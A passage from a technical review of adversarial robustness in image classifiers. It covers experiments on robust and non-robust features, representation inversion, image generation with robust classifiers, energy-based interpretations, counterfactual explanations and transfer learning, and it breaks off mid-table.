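For every class c, the second term lowers the loss when the gradient of that class's score points in the same direction as a target g_c(x). The cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so the loss doesn't directly encourage small gradients.

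Ganz and colleagues tried several kinds of target. The simplest is the direction from the current image to one fixed image of class c, or to the average of all training images of that class. A more principled target is a diffusion model's score for images of class c minus its score for images in general. By Bayes' rule, this difference is the gradient of log p(c | x), the quantity in Theorem 2. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

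| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack, ℓ2, 0.5 (%) | AutoAttack, ℓ∞, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

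All three targets made the network much more robust. Masked gradients are unlikely to explain this, because AutoAttack includes a search that doesn't use gradients. Raising λ made the gradients look more aligned and the networks more robust. The method still reduced clean accuracy, as robust training usually does, and the best version lost 15 points, more than either adversarially trained network.

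The method did better where training images were scarce. On STL, a dataset with 5,000 labelled training photographs, the class-average target gave 70.7% clean accuracy and 58.9% under ℓ2 attack, compared with 55.0% and 46.0% for training against ℓ2 attacks. Alignment also helped networks that were already robust. When Ganz and colleagues added diffusion-model targets to TRADES on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 45.8% under ℓ∞ attack and by 1.6 points on clean images.

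These experiments show that training for aligned gradients can produce robustness, but not that the gradients' resemblance to objects causes it. When the target is based on the class average, it equals that average minus the current image, so a slight change to the image barely changes the target. If a network's gradients match this target at every training image, they vary slowly from one image to the next, and this smoothness could explain the robustness. Etmann and colleagues had raised a similar concern about a penalty they proposed for increasing alignment, because it would also limit the size of the gradient.

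The results with one image per class fit this explanation. An arbitrary photograph of a ship shows little about how any other picture should change to look like a ship, yet using one as the target worked about as well as using the class average. The diffusion-model targets worked better than either, so the content of the targets probably matters too. Training networks towards equally smooth targets that resemble nothing would help to separate the two explanations.

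## Experiments that separate robust from non-robust features

In the linear and Gaussian models of the previous section, a classifier relies on fragile inputs under standard training and stops using them under adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea on photographs in the same paper that presents their Gaussian model. They changed the training images so that only some of the patterns in them still predicted the label, then trained new networks on these images in the standard way.

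### Useful and robust features

In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They take two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and scale each feature to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. A feature is ρ-useful if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho$$

and γ-robustly useful if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

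The first average measures how well the feature agrees with the label. The second measures this agreement after an attacker has applied to each image the permitted alteration δ that reduces the agreement most. A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive first average and a negative second one.

The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues contains both robust and non-robust features. The two averages below use the earlier numbers, including a budget of 0.06.

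| Feature | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| The average of the weak features | 0.95 | −0.95 |

On clean images, the fragile feature is even slightly more useful than the one that survives an attack.

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies, in August 2019. In one of them, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for such features in a linear task, telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. None of the main directions of variation in the images was both useful and non-robust, but adding up many fragile, nearly useless directions produced a feature that was both, much like the average in the table.

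Goh also found a flaw in the definition of useful, non-robust features. Suppose a robust feature has a usefulness of 0.9, which an attack can lower to 0.8, and an unrelated feature has a usefulness of 0, which an attack can lower to −5. Their sum, rescaled to a variance of one, has a usefulness of 0.64 on clean images and about −3 under attack. The definition counts this sum as useful and non-robust, although all of its usefulness comes from the robust feature.

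### Rebuilding images from a robust representation

The first experiment tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues proceeded like this:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image, say a ship, and record its representation in the robust network.
3. Draw another training image at random, whatever its class, say a frog.
4. Change the frog in 1,000 gradient steps so that its representation comes as close as possible to the ship's. No budget limits this change.
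5. Label the result "ship", and repeat for the whole training set.

The starting image is unrelated to the label, so patterns that the robust network ignores should stop predicting the label, while the patterns it uses should predict it as well as before. As a control, the group built a second set the same way from a standard network's representation. They tested all networks on the original test images.

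| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ2, 0.25 (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ2, 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Standard training on the robust images, without adversarial examples, produced a partly robust network. Training other architectures on these images gave the same results, so the images don't just encode the weights of the network that produced them. The control images look mostly like their random starting pictures, but a network could still learn the right classes from them.

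The inherited robustness is weak, however. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the construction and measured 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, not far below the original figure. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, used an attack that aims at one chosen wrong class and is weaker than AutoAttack. They measured 42.2% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for their adversarially trained network.

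To find out why, Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the training images again, this time from the representation of the network trained on the robust images. The new images resembled their random starting pictures, as images built from a standard network do. Standard training had apparently found non-robust features even in a dataset designed to exclude them. This is plausible if a robust feature can consist of many non-robust ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) report in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that some non-robust features in standard networks respond to the same patterns in the data as robust features do.

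### Learning from images with wrong labels

The better-known experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough for ordinary accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image, then used 100 steps of PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make a standard ResNet-50 assign the image to that class. They replaced the image's original label with the target. One version of the experiment used random targets, while a deterministic version used the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every truck "airplane". To a person, the altered images look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

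They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on the original test images with their true labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (%) | Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, deterministic targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet scores are harder to interpret because the dataset draws on 203 ImageNet classes, 118 of which are dogs. If its test set keeps those proportions, the scores mostly reflect how well the networks recognise dogs. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same ten classes, the networks scored 55% with random targets and 44% with deterministic ones.

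The deterministic version has lower scores but is the stricter test. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains this using a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can shift by at most 0.1. The attack pushes each image towards its new label.

| Labels | Feature in images labelled "cat" | Feature in images labelled "dog" |
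|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1 for cats, −0.9 for dogs, mean 0.1 | 0.9 for cats, −1.1 for dogs, mean −0.1 |
| Swapped | −0.9, all dogs | 0.9, all cats |

With random labels, the robust feature keeps a faint correlation with the label, in the same direction as in real data, so a network could learn to recognise real cats by a visible feature. With swapped labels, a network that relies on the feature will call every real cat a dog. Robust features can therefore only lower accuracy in the deterministic version, and any accuracy above chance must come from other features.

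The deterministic version also rules out Goh's mixed features. Attacking such a feature would change its useless part and leave its robust part tied to the original class. A network trained on the new labels would then associate the robust part with the wrong class and fail on the test images.

Ilyas and colleagues also counted how often the network trained on deterministic targets predicted the shifted class, such as "deer" for a cat. It predicted the shifted class for 16.2% of test images and the true class for 43.7%. When they used a robust network to make the alterations, the network trained on the altered images predicted the true class for only 5.8% of test images and the shifted class for 65.5%. Small alterations can rarely change a robust network's prediction, so these alterations contained little that the new network could learn from, and it learned to match the visible content to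 the wrong labels.

Independent groups got similar results. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, list several successful replications and no failed ones. In 2026, Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with deterministic ones. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) proves that, in very wide two-layer networks, adversarial perturbations carry enough information about the classes for a new network to learn them.

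### Robust features that leak

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of the random-target result comes from robust features. Goh took the ten features of a provably robust linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on the altered images using these features alone. Its accuracy on the original test images was 23.5% with random targets and 6.8% with deterministic targets.

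Some of the 63.3% may therefore come from faint traces of robust features. The true share could be larger than Goh's figure suggests, since a deep network could pick up more than crude linear features do. Goh found no leakage in the deterministic version, where the score was below chance, as expected when robust features point to the wrong class.

### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can succeed without using any feature that other networks share. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient towards the target class. Nakkiran added a term that keeps ten other ResNet-18 networks, trained on the same data from different random initializations, confident in the true class, so the perturbation has to fool one network without fooling the other ten.

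| Attack (ℓ∞, 8/255) | Fools the attacked network (%) | Fools a newly trained network (%) | True-class accuracy after training on the altered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The last column comes from a repeat of the deterministic experiment. After training on Nakkiran's examples, the network predicted the shifted class for 75.9% of test images, so it had learned the visible content and nothing about the true labels. After training on PGD examples, it also predicted the shifted class more often than the true one (40.4% to 23.7%), although 23.7% is still far more than visible features alone could give. Ilyas and colleagues had found the opposite preference with a small ℓ2 budget, so how strongly a network favours non-robust features over visible ones evidently depends on the attack and the training details.

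Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. The images are plain black or plain white, with a little noise on each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that checks whether an image is dark or light is robust to alterations as large as 0.9. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it had memorised nearly all of 10,000 such images, including the wrong labels, an alteration of 0.01 changed its predictions on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass over the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

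In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that such "bugs" exist. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples depend on useful features, so fixing bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples don't fool other networks, and that other networks learn nothing from them. This fits an earlier result by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained five architectures on the deterministic set built from a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often.

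A different objection is that the new network merely copies the old one. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, labelled with its incorrect predictions. A new network trained on these unaltered images reached 49.7% test accuracy. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a new network trained only on those pictures correctly classified 91% of real handwritten digits. Wallace concludes that the labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that this kind of learning doesn't require adversarial alterations.

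Engstrom and colleagues answer with their own hypothesis, that features pass from one network to the other. If a network misclassifies a horse on grass as a frog, the next network learns from that label that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is often true. Nakkiran's examples support this reply. Their labels match the attacked network's outputs just as well, but a new network learns nothing useful from them. It is therefore not enough for the labels to agree with an existing network's outputs, and the images must also contain something that predicts the true classes.

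### Learning without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether non-robust features help methods that learn without labels. They took the images rebuilt from a robust network and from a standard network in the first experiment, and trained on them with masked image modelling (filling in hidden patches), diffusion models and contrastive learning, which gives distorted copies of the same picture similar representations. They then fitted a linear classifier to each resulting representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images.

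For CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these three methods and standard supervised training was 0.79 for the robust images and 0.31 for the non-robust ones. For Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.67 and 0.13, although supervised training on the non-robust images gave 0.65. Adversarial examples readily fooled other architectures trained with labels but rarely fooled networks trained by a different method, even when the architecture was the same. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, not real features.

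That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A non-robust image looks like a random starting picture and contains only a faint pattern related to its label, so a method that never sees labels will mostly learn the starting picture. The low ratios show that such methods pass over faint patterns when something more visible is available. They don't show that the patterns fail to predict the class, and under the original definition a feature is useful if it predicts the class. The result does narrow Ilyas and colleagues' claim that any two models are likely to learn similar non-robust features. The claim seems to hold mainly for models trained in the same way.

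### Sorting adversarial examples

Since both kinds of adversarial example exist, Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averaged their outputs. For each successful attack, they measured how far this average moved between the original and altered images, then divided by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the other copies' outputs also shift as they would for a change of class. A score near 0 means the alteration exploits a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug.

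The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.10.

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard ResNet-50 (%) | Robust ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5 |

With a very small perturbation budget, most successful attacks on the standard network are bugs. At a budget of 8/255, nearly all successful attacks change features that the other copies share. The robust network shows the same shift, but only at much larger budgets.

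Bugs are also less stable. The group applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to images altered by ordinary PGD and to examples made by Nakkiran's method. The attacked network kept its wrong answer 95% of the time on the PGD images, but returned to the correct class 86% of the time on Nakkiran's examples.

The score would count a flaw as a feature if all five networks shared it for reasons unrelated to the data. This could happen because the comparison networks have the same architecture, training set and training method as the attacked one. Crawford and colleagues themselves expect the two kinds to form a continuum.

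### What adversarial training changes

Crawford and colleagues compared adversarial training with sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to withstand small changes to its weights instead of its input. They measured the smallest alteration that fools a network when the attacker follows the gradients of its sister copies, which forces the attacker to change features the networks share. On CIFAR-10, this alteration averaged 0.013 (about 3/255) with either standard training or sharpness-aware minimization, and 0.051 (13/255) with adversarial training. Sharpness-aware minimization still reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64% to 28%. Adversarial training therefore makes the features themselves harder to change, as well as reducing the quirks of one network.

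This supports Tsipras and colleagues' explanation of the accuracy loss, since the features that a robust network gives up do help on ordinary images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they repeated the random-target experiment on five medical datasets. Networks trained only on the altered images reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. They did not use deterministic targets, so leaked robust features may account for part of these scores.

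Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on slides with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Mouton and colleagues found similar gains on corrupted images from all the other datasets except the chest X-rays. Features that a small attack can reverse therefore also seem to fail under accidental damage, at least in small medical images. Robust ImageNet models mostly did worse than standard ones on shifted photographs, so the benefit may not be general.

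None of these experiments shows what a non-robust feature looks like in a photograph. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) assumes in its theoretical model that robust features are strong signals in a few patches, such as a cat's ears, and that non-robust ones are faint textures elsewhere. Two of the Distill commenters, Hendrycks and Gilmer, pointed to networks that classify images using only fine detail that people can hardly see. Both ideas are plausible, but experiments with the constructed datasets can't test them because those experiments identify features only by their effect on a network's accuracy.

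The robust features in the first experiment are likewise defined only as whatever the last layer of an adversarially trained network responds to. The procedure doesn't require them to be ears, wheels or anything else a person would name.

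## Experiments that invert and visualise representations

A representation is a list of numbers, and searching for an image that produces those numbers is one way to find out what information they contain. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, ran such searches on standard and robust networks and found that the images from the robust networks were much easier to recognise. Others have since used similar searches to generate pictures, explain decisions and improve image generators.

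### Inverting a representation

Inversion starts from a source image x₁ and changes it until its representation matches that of a target image x₂:

$$x_1'=x_1+\arg\min_{\delta}\;\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

R(x) is the representation of image x, and δ is the change to the source. Gradient descent finds δ. Ilyas and colleagues used the same method to rebuild their training images.

Two images can share a representation without looking alike. In the three-pixel network from the first section, the images (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.7, 0, 1) both have the representation (1.4, 0), although the third pixel is grey in the first and white in the second. A search that starts from the second image and targets the first image's representation stops at once, because the representations already match. Inversion can therefore reveal differences between images that a network discards. A ResNet-50 must discard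 many, since it reduces 150,528 input values to 2,048 activations.

Engstrom and colleagues used ResNet-50s for ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet. They trained the robust networks with an ℓ2 budget of 3, enough to change every value in an image by about 2 levels out of 255. On Restricted ImageNet, the robust network had 92.4% clean accuracy and the standard one had 98.0%. On ImageNet, the figures were 57.9% and 76.1%. Each inversion ran for 10,000 steps, with practically no limit on how much the image could change.

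With the standard network, the search matched the representations closely, but the result usually still looked like the source image. The robust network produced results that resembled the target in its main features, though not in every detail, whether the search started from different source images or from random noise. This also worked when the target was a kaleidoscope pattern or a photograph from an ImageNet class that Restricted ImageNet leaves out. The robust representation must therefore keep more information than is needed to tell the nine training classes apart.

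Inversion can also blend two photographs. Engstrom and colleagues averaged the photographs' representations in varying proportions and inverted each average. With the robust network, one photograph turned into the other through plausible intermediate images. With the standard network, the results looked like double exposures, because the search started from the photographs' averaged pixels and barely changed their appearance.

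### How far the image has to move

These comparisons are visual, but Engstrom and colleagues also ran one numerical test. They repeated the inversion with a limit on the ℓ2 distance between the result and the source image, raising the limit in steps from a few units to several hundred. At each limit they measured how closely the result's representation matched the target's. A small change to the image was enough for a close match in the standard network, whereas the robust network required a limit far larger than its training budget of 3.

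Adversarial training only penalises errors within 3 units of each training image, so a network could satisfy the training objective and still let an attacker match any representation with a slightly larger change. The test shows that training also affects how the network responds to changes much larger than 3 units.

The distance test doesn't show that the representation records anything a person would recognise. Suppose a representation consisted of 2,048 random weighted sums of the pixels, and two photographs typically differed by a third of the full range at each pixel value, a distance of about 130. Matching one photograph's sums to the other's would take a change of about 15, five times the training budget, but the result would look like the source with some grain. The test is convincing only together with the pictures, in which features of the target appear even when the limit is too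 tight for a good match. A failed search also doesn't prove that no closer match exists, just as a failed attack doesn't prove robustness.

### Visualising and adding single features

Feature visualisation searches for an image that makes one entry of the representation as large as possible. For the unit h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) in the three-pixel network, the search would make the first pixel white and the second black, and leave the third unchanged because h₁ does not depend on it.

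Engstrom and colleagues ran this search for 200 steps per feature, starting from photographs and from noise. Images from the standard network either stayed close to the starting image or filled with patterns that were hard to make out. Images from the robust network showed recognisable features, and the same entry produced the same kind of feature from different starting images. As a check, they picked two entries at random and found the test photographs that activated each one most. These photographs contained the feature in the synthesised image.

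Stopping the search early adds a feature to a photograph without destroying the rest of it. The group stopped as soon as the chosen entry became the largest in the representation, and so added stripes to some animals and red limbs to others.

Researchers had produced attractive visualisations of standard networks, but only by restricting the search for an image. They shifted or rotated the image at random between steps, smoothed the gradients, or allowed only images from a separate generator. Engstrom and colleagues object that such restrictions make it hard to tell what comes from the network and what comes from the method. They also found that random shifts and rotations made last-layer features in VGG16, an older network known for good visualisations, look better, but the features were still harder to recognise than those of the robust ResNet-50.

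Adversarial training is also a restriction, applied during training instead of during the search for an image. The resulting picture comes from the network alone, but it can't show what a standard network's features are, because the adversarially trained network is a different network and is 18 points less accurate on ImageNet.

The group chose many of the features and starting images at random, so the pictures aren't just the best of a large batch. But nobody rated how recognisable the features were, and the researchers themselves supplied names such as "red limbs". The image that maximises an entry also shows only one extreme of its behaviour. An entry that responds most strongly to stripes could respond moderately to fences, keyboards and wet roads, and ordinary photographs mostly produce moderate responses.

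### Generating images with one classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, applied the same search to whole classes. To generate an image of a dog, they fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of the dog photographs and drew a blurry starting image from it. They then used PGD to lower the loss for the label "dog" while keeping the result within a large ℓ2 distance of the starting image.

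They measured image quality in two ways, both based on an image classifier called Inception. The Inception Score is high when Inception labels each generated image confidently and the labels vary from image to image. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much Inception's activations differ between generated and real images, so lower is better. The table gives Inception Scores, including those of two generative adversarial networks (GANs) for comparison. A GAN trains a generator to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones.

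| Source of images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 |
| WGAN-GP, an older GAN | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| One robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

On ImageNet, a classifier with only 45% accuracy achieved a better Inception Score than BigGAN, the best GAN of the time, but its FID was far worse (36.0 against 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so the Inception network is likely to label them with high confidence. The Inception Score is therefore a poor measure for images made by maximising a classifier's output, and the FID is more believable.

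The same classifiers could fill in missing parts of photographs, turn sketches into animals and sharpen small images. The group compared the results with the true images only for sharpening. On photographs reduced eightfold, the robust classifier's reconstructions had a signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 decibels, compared with 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard way to enlarge images. That is about 5% less squared error, a much smaller gain than a viewer would expect from the sharper pictures.

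Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras and used them to turn images of one animal into images of the other. This worked with a classifier trained against ℓ2 attacks, but one trained against ℓ∞ attacks gave poor results. They suspect that when a task is this easy, even an adversarially trained classifier can rely on the background instead of the animal.

Robust networks that label every pixel can also fill in missing regions of an image. *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-aligned Gradients* (2022) found that they did so more plausibly than a standard network. But on clean images, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was only 32.2% for the robust network, compared with 60.5% for the standard one, though the robust network hadn't finished training.

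### Classifiers as energy functions

An energy-based model assigns each image x a number E(x), its energy, and treats the probability of the image as proportional to exp(−E(x)). Images with low energy are the likely ones. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to read energies from the logits of an ordinary classifier. If f_k(x) is the logit of class k, then

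$$E(x,y)=-f_y(x),\qquad E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

E(x, y) is the energy of the image together with the label y. The cross-entropy loss is exactly E(x, y) − E(x).

If an image has logits of 5, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct, then E(x, y) is −5, E(x) is −5.02 and the loss is 0.02. Adding 10 to every logit lowers both energies by 10 and leaves the loss unchanged, but makes the image about 22,000 times as likely under the model. Standard training does not correct this, so a standard classifier's energies need not reflect which images are realistic.

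*Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) used these formulas to study attacks. An attack can raise the loss by raising E(x, y) or by lowering E(x). Against a standard CIFAR-10 network, PGD did both, so the altered images had much lower energy than real photographs, and the network in effect assigned them a higher likelihood. Adversarial training has to undo this to classify both kinds correctly. Across eight robust networks, the energies of original and altered images tended to be closer when robust accuracy was higher.

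The energy of a robust classifier is smooth around real images. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) used this smoothness to explain why such classifiers can generate images. A search for lower energy near a real image should find other realistic images rather than noise.

Adversarial training gives no such assurance far from real images, where the result depends heavily on the starting image. Mirza and colleagues generated CIFAR-10 images with one robust network from different starting points. The FID was 357 when they started from random noise and 65 when they started from a normal distribution fitted to each class, as Santurkar and colleagues had done. Much of the realism in these pictures must come from the starting image, which already has the typical colours and layout of its class.

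Greater robustness doesn't reliably produce better images. Mirza and colleagues used the same method to generate images from four networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives misclassified images more weight.

| Training | Robust accuracy (%) | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49.25 | 7.96 | 72.15 |
| TRADES | 53.08 | 7.19 | 72.51 |
| MART, extra photographs | 56.29 | 8.11 | 66.98 |
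| TRADES, generated images, 2023 | 70.69 | 7.66 | 97.38 |

The most robust network had the worst FID by a wide margin. Among networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, the order was reversed, with an FID of 30.74 for the 2023 method and 45.19 for plain PGD training. Both ℓ2 networks had lower FIDs than all four networks in the table, so the norm of the attack seems to matter more than the amount of robustness.

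A small perturbation budget may even be enough. *MAGIC* (2022) generates images with a classifier trained at a small budget, which keeps clean accuracy high, though the method also uses a GAN to narrow the search. The segmentation paper cites a finding by Aggarwal and colleagues that training against a weak attack can produce aligned gradients with almost no robustness.

Generated images can also score well but lack variety. In *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) noticed that the cars generated by their earlier method were mostly red. They blamed the starting images, which varied along each class's main directions of variation. Starting instead from small groups of similar photographs gave more varied cars, but the best network's FID worsened from 30.74 to 49.79. They describe the loss of quality as slight, which understates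 a change of that size.

Some models trained for both classification and generation do much better. Of the six that Mirza and colleagues list for CIFAR-10, the best has an FID of 9.41, but three have FIDs of 37 to 38, worse than the 30.74 of the best robust classifier. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) adds robustness as a third aim by training a network to give clean, altered and generated images similar energies. In *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (2026), Yin, Zhang and colleagues use PGD to make images and train the model to raise their energy. They reached an FID of 3.29 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, better than some well-known diffusion models. These results confirm that adversarial training can shape an energy function well, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary robust classifiers, which never train on generation and produce far worse images.

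### Visual counterfactual explanations

A visual counterfactual explanation is a small, realistic change to a photograph that would change the classifier's answer. If a network calls a picture a wolf, the counterfactual might show what would have made it a husky. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) finds such a change by solving

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;p_t(x+\delta)$$

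where p_t is the network's confidence in the chosen class t. This is a targeted attack with a budget large enough to see. With a standard network it yields noise that means nothing to a person, so the paper calls robustness a necessary requirement for counterfactuals made directly in pixels.

Counterfactuals are more informative than feature visualisations in one respect, because the change to the image demonstrably alters the classifier's decision. But they don't show which part of the change was responsible. If the change adds both pointed ears and snow in the background, either one might be responsible.

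Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, report this problem in earlier methods, which made irrelevant changes to backgrounds. They limited the change differently, so that it was concentrated on fewer pixels, and used the results to find ImageNet classes that networks recognise partly by misleading cues. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, go further and allow changes only inside a region chosen in advance. If the region contains only the ears and the classifier's answer still changes, changes to the snow can't be the reason.

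However, most people who want to explain a classifier's decisions have a standard classifier. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to any ImageNet classifier by using a diffusion model to make the changes. It also used a second, robust classifier to keep each step in a meaningful direction, because the standard classifier's own gradient could still lead to meaningless changes.

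The resulting images look realistic and change the standard classifier's prediction. But the visible features may be the ones the robust classifier uses, even though the standard classifier's prediction also changes. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) does not use a robust classifier. It uses a saliency method to choose the region and prunes the standard classifier's gradient before a diffusion model makes the change. The images still depend on what the diffusion model has learned about realistic pictures, so realism alone is not evidence that the classifier uses the features shown.

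### Guiding diffusion and flow models

Robust gradients can also be tested by how useful they are to another program, rather than by anyone's impression of a picture. A classifier can steer a diffusion model towards a class by adding the gradient of log p(class | image) to the model's own correction at each generation step. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) trained a robust classifier for partly noisy images and found that its gradients produced better pictures than a standard classifier's. *Enhancing Consistency-Based Image Generation via Adversarialy-Trained Classification and Energy-Based Discrimination* (2024) uses an adversarially trained classifier to improve images from a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that needs very few steps.

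In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) compared a robust classifier with a network trained to estimate the score, the direction towards more probable images. They used each to correct flow matching, in which a network moves noise towards an image along a smooth path. Running the path backwards from real photographs gives half-formed images that would lead to perfect results. They trained the classifier adversarially to tell these from the half-formed images of the normal forward process, then used its gradient to push the forward images towards the better ones. The table gives the FID on CIFAR-10.

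| Corrections per image | Robust classifier | Score network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.34 | 4.34 |
| 1 | 3.57 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 3.48 | 3.38 |
| 11 | 3.48 | 3.37 |

A single correction by the classifier brought most of the improvement. Without adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and further corrections no longer helped consistently. Robust training thus makes a classifier's gradients more useful for moving images towards realistic ones, as expected from the explanations based on the image manifold. The score network still did slightly better with half the computation per correction, and Bojan and colleagues used only that network when they moved on to ImageNet.

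## Comparisons of representations by transfer, similarity and visual cues

Researchers study representations across sets of trained networks by reusing the networks on new datasets, comparing their activations on the same images, or testing them on images that lack a particular cue, such as texture. These measurements can show how useful a representation is for other tasks and whether different robust networks learn the same one, which pictures made with a single robust network can't show. Others can check the numerical results, but when a property changes along with robustness across many networks, the cause may instead be lower clean accuracy or a different training recipe.

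### Transfer to other datasets

Transfer learning takes a network trained on one dataset, usually ImageNet, and adapts it to another. Fixed-feature transfer freezes the representation and trains only a new linear output layer. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, starting from the values learned on the first dataset.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that robust networks transferred better than standard ones, despite having lower ImageNet accuracy. Among standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to transfer better. The study trained four sizes of ResNet on ImageNet, both with standard training and with adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks at several budgets, and transferred them to 12 datasets. For each dataset, it compared the best robust network with the best standard one. The budget and architecture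 were chosen in separate runs, so that a lucky run could not decide the final score. The table gives accuracy on eight of the datasets and the mean for all 12.

| Target dataset | Fixed features, standard (%) | Fixed features, robust (%) | Fine-tuned, standard (%) | Fine-tuned, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| Cars | 44.5 | 51.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
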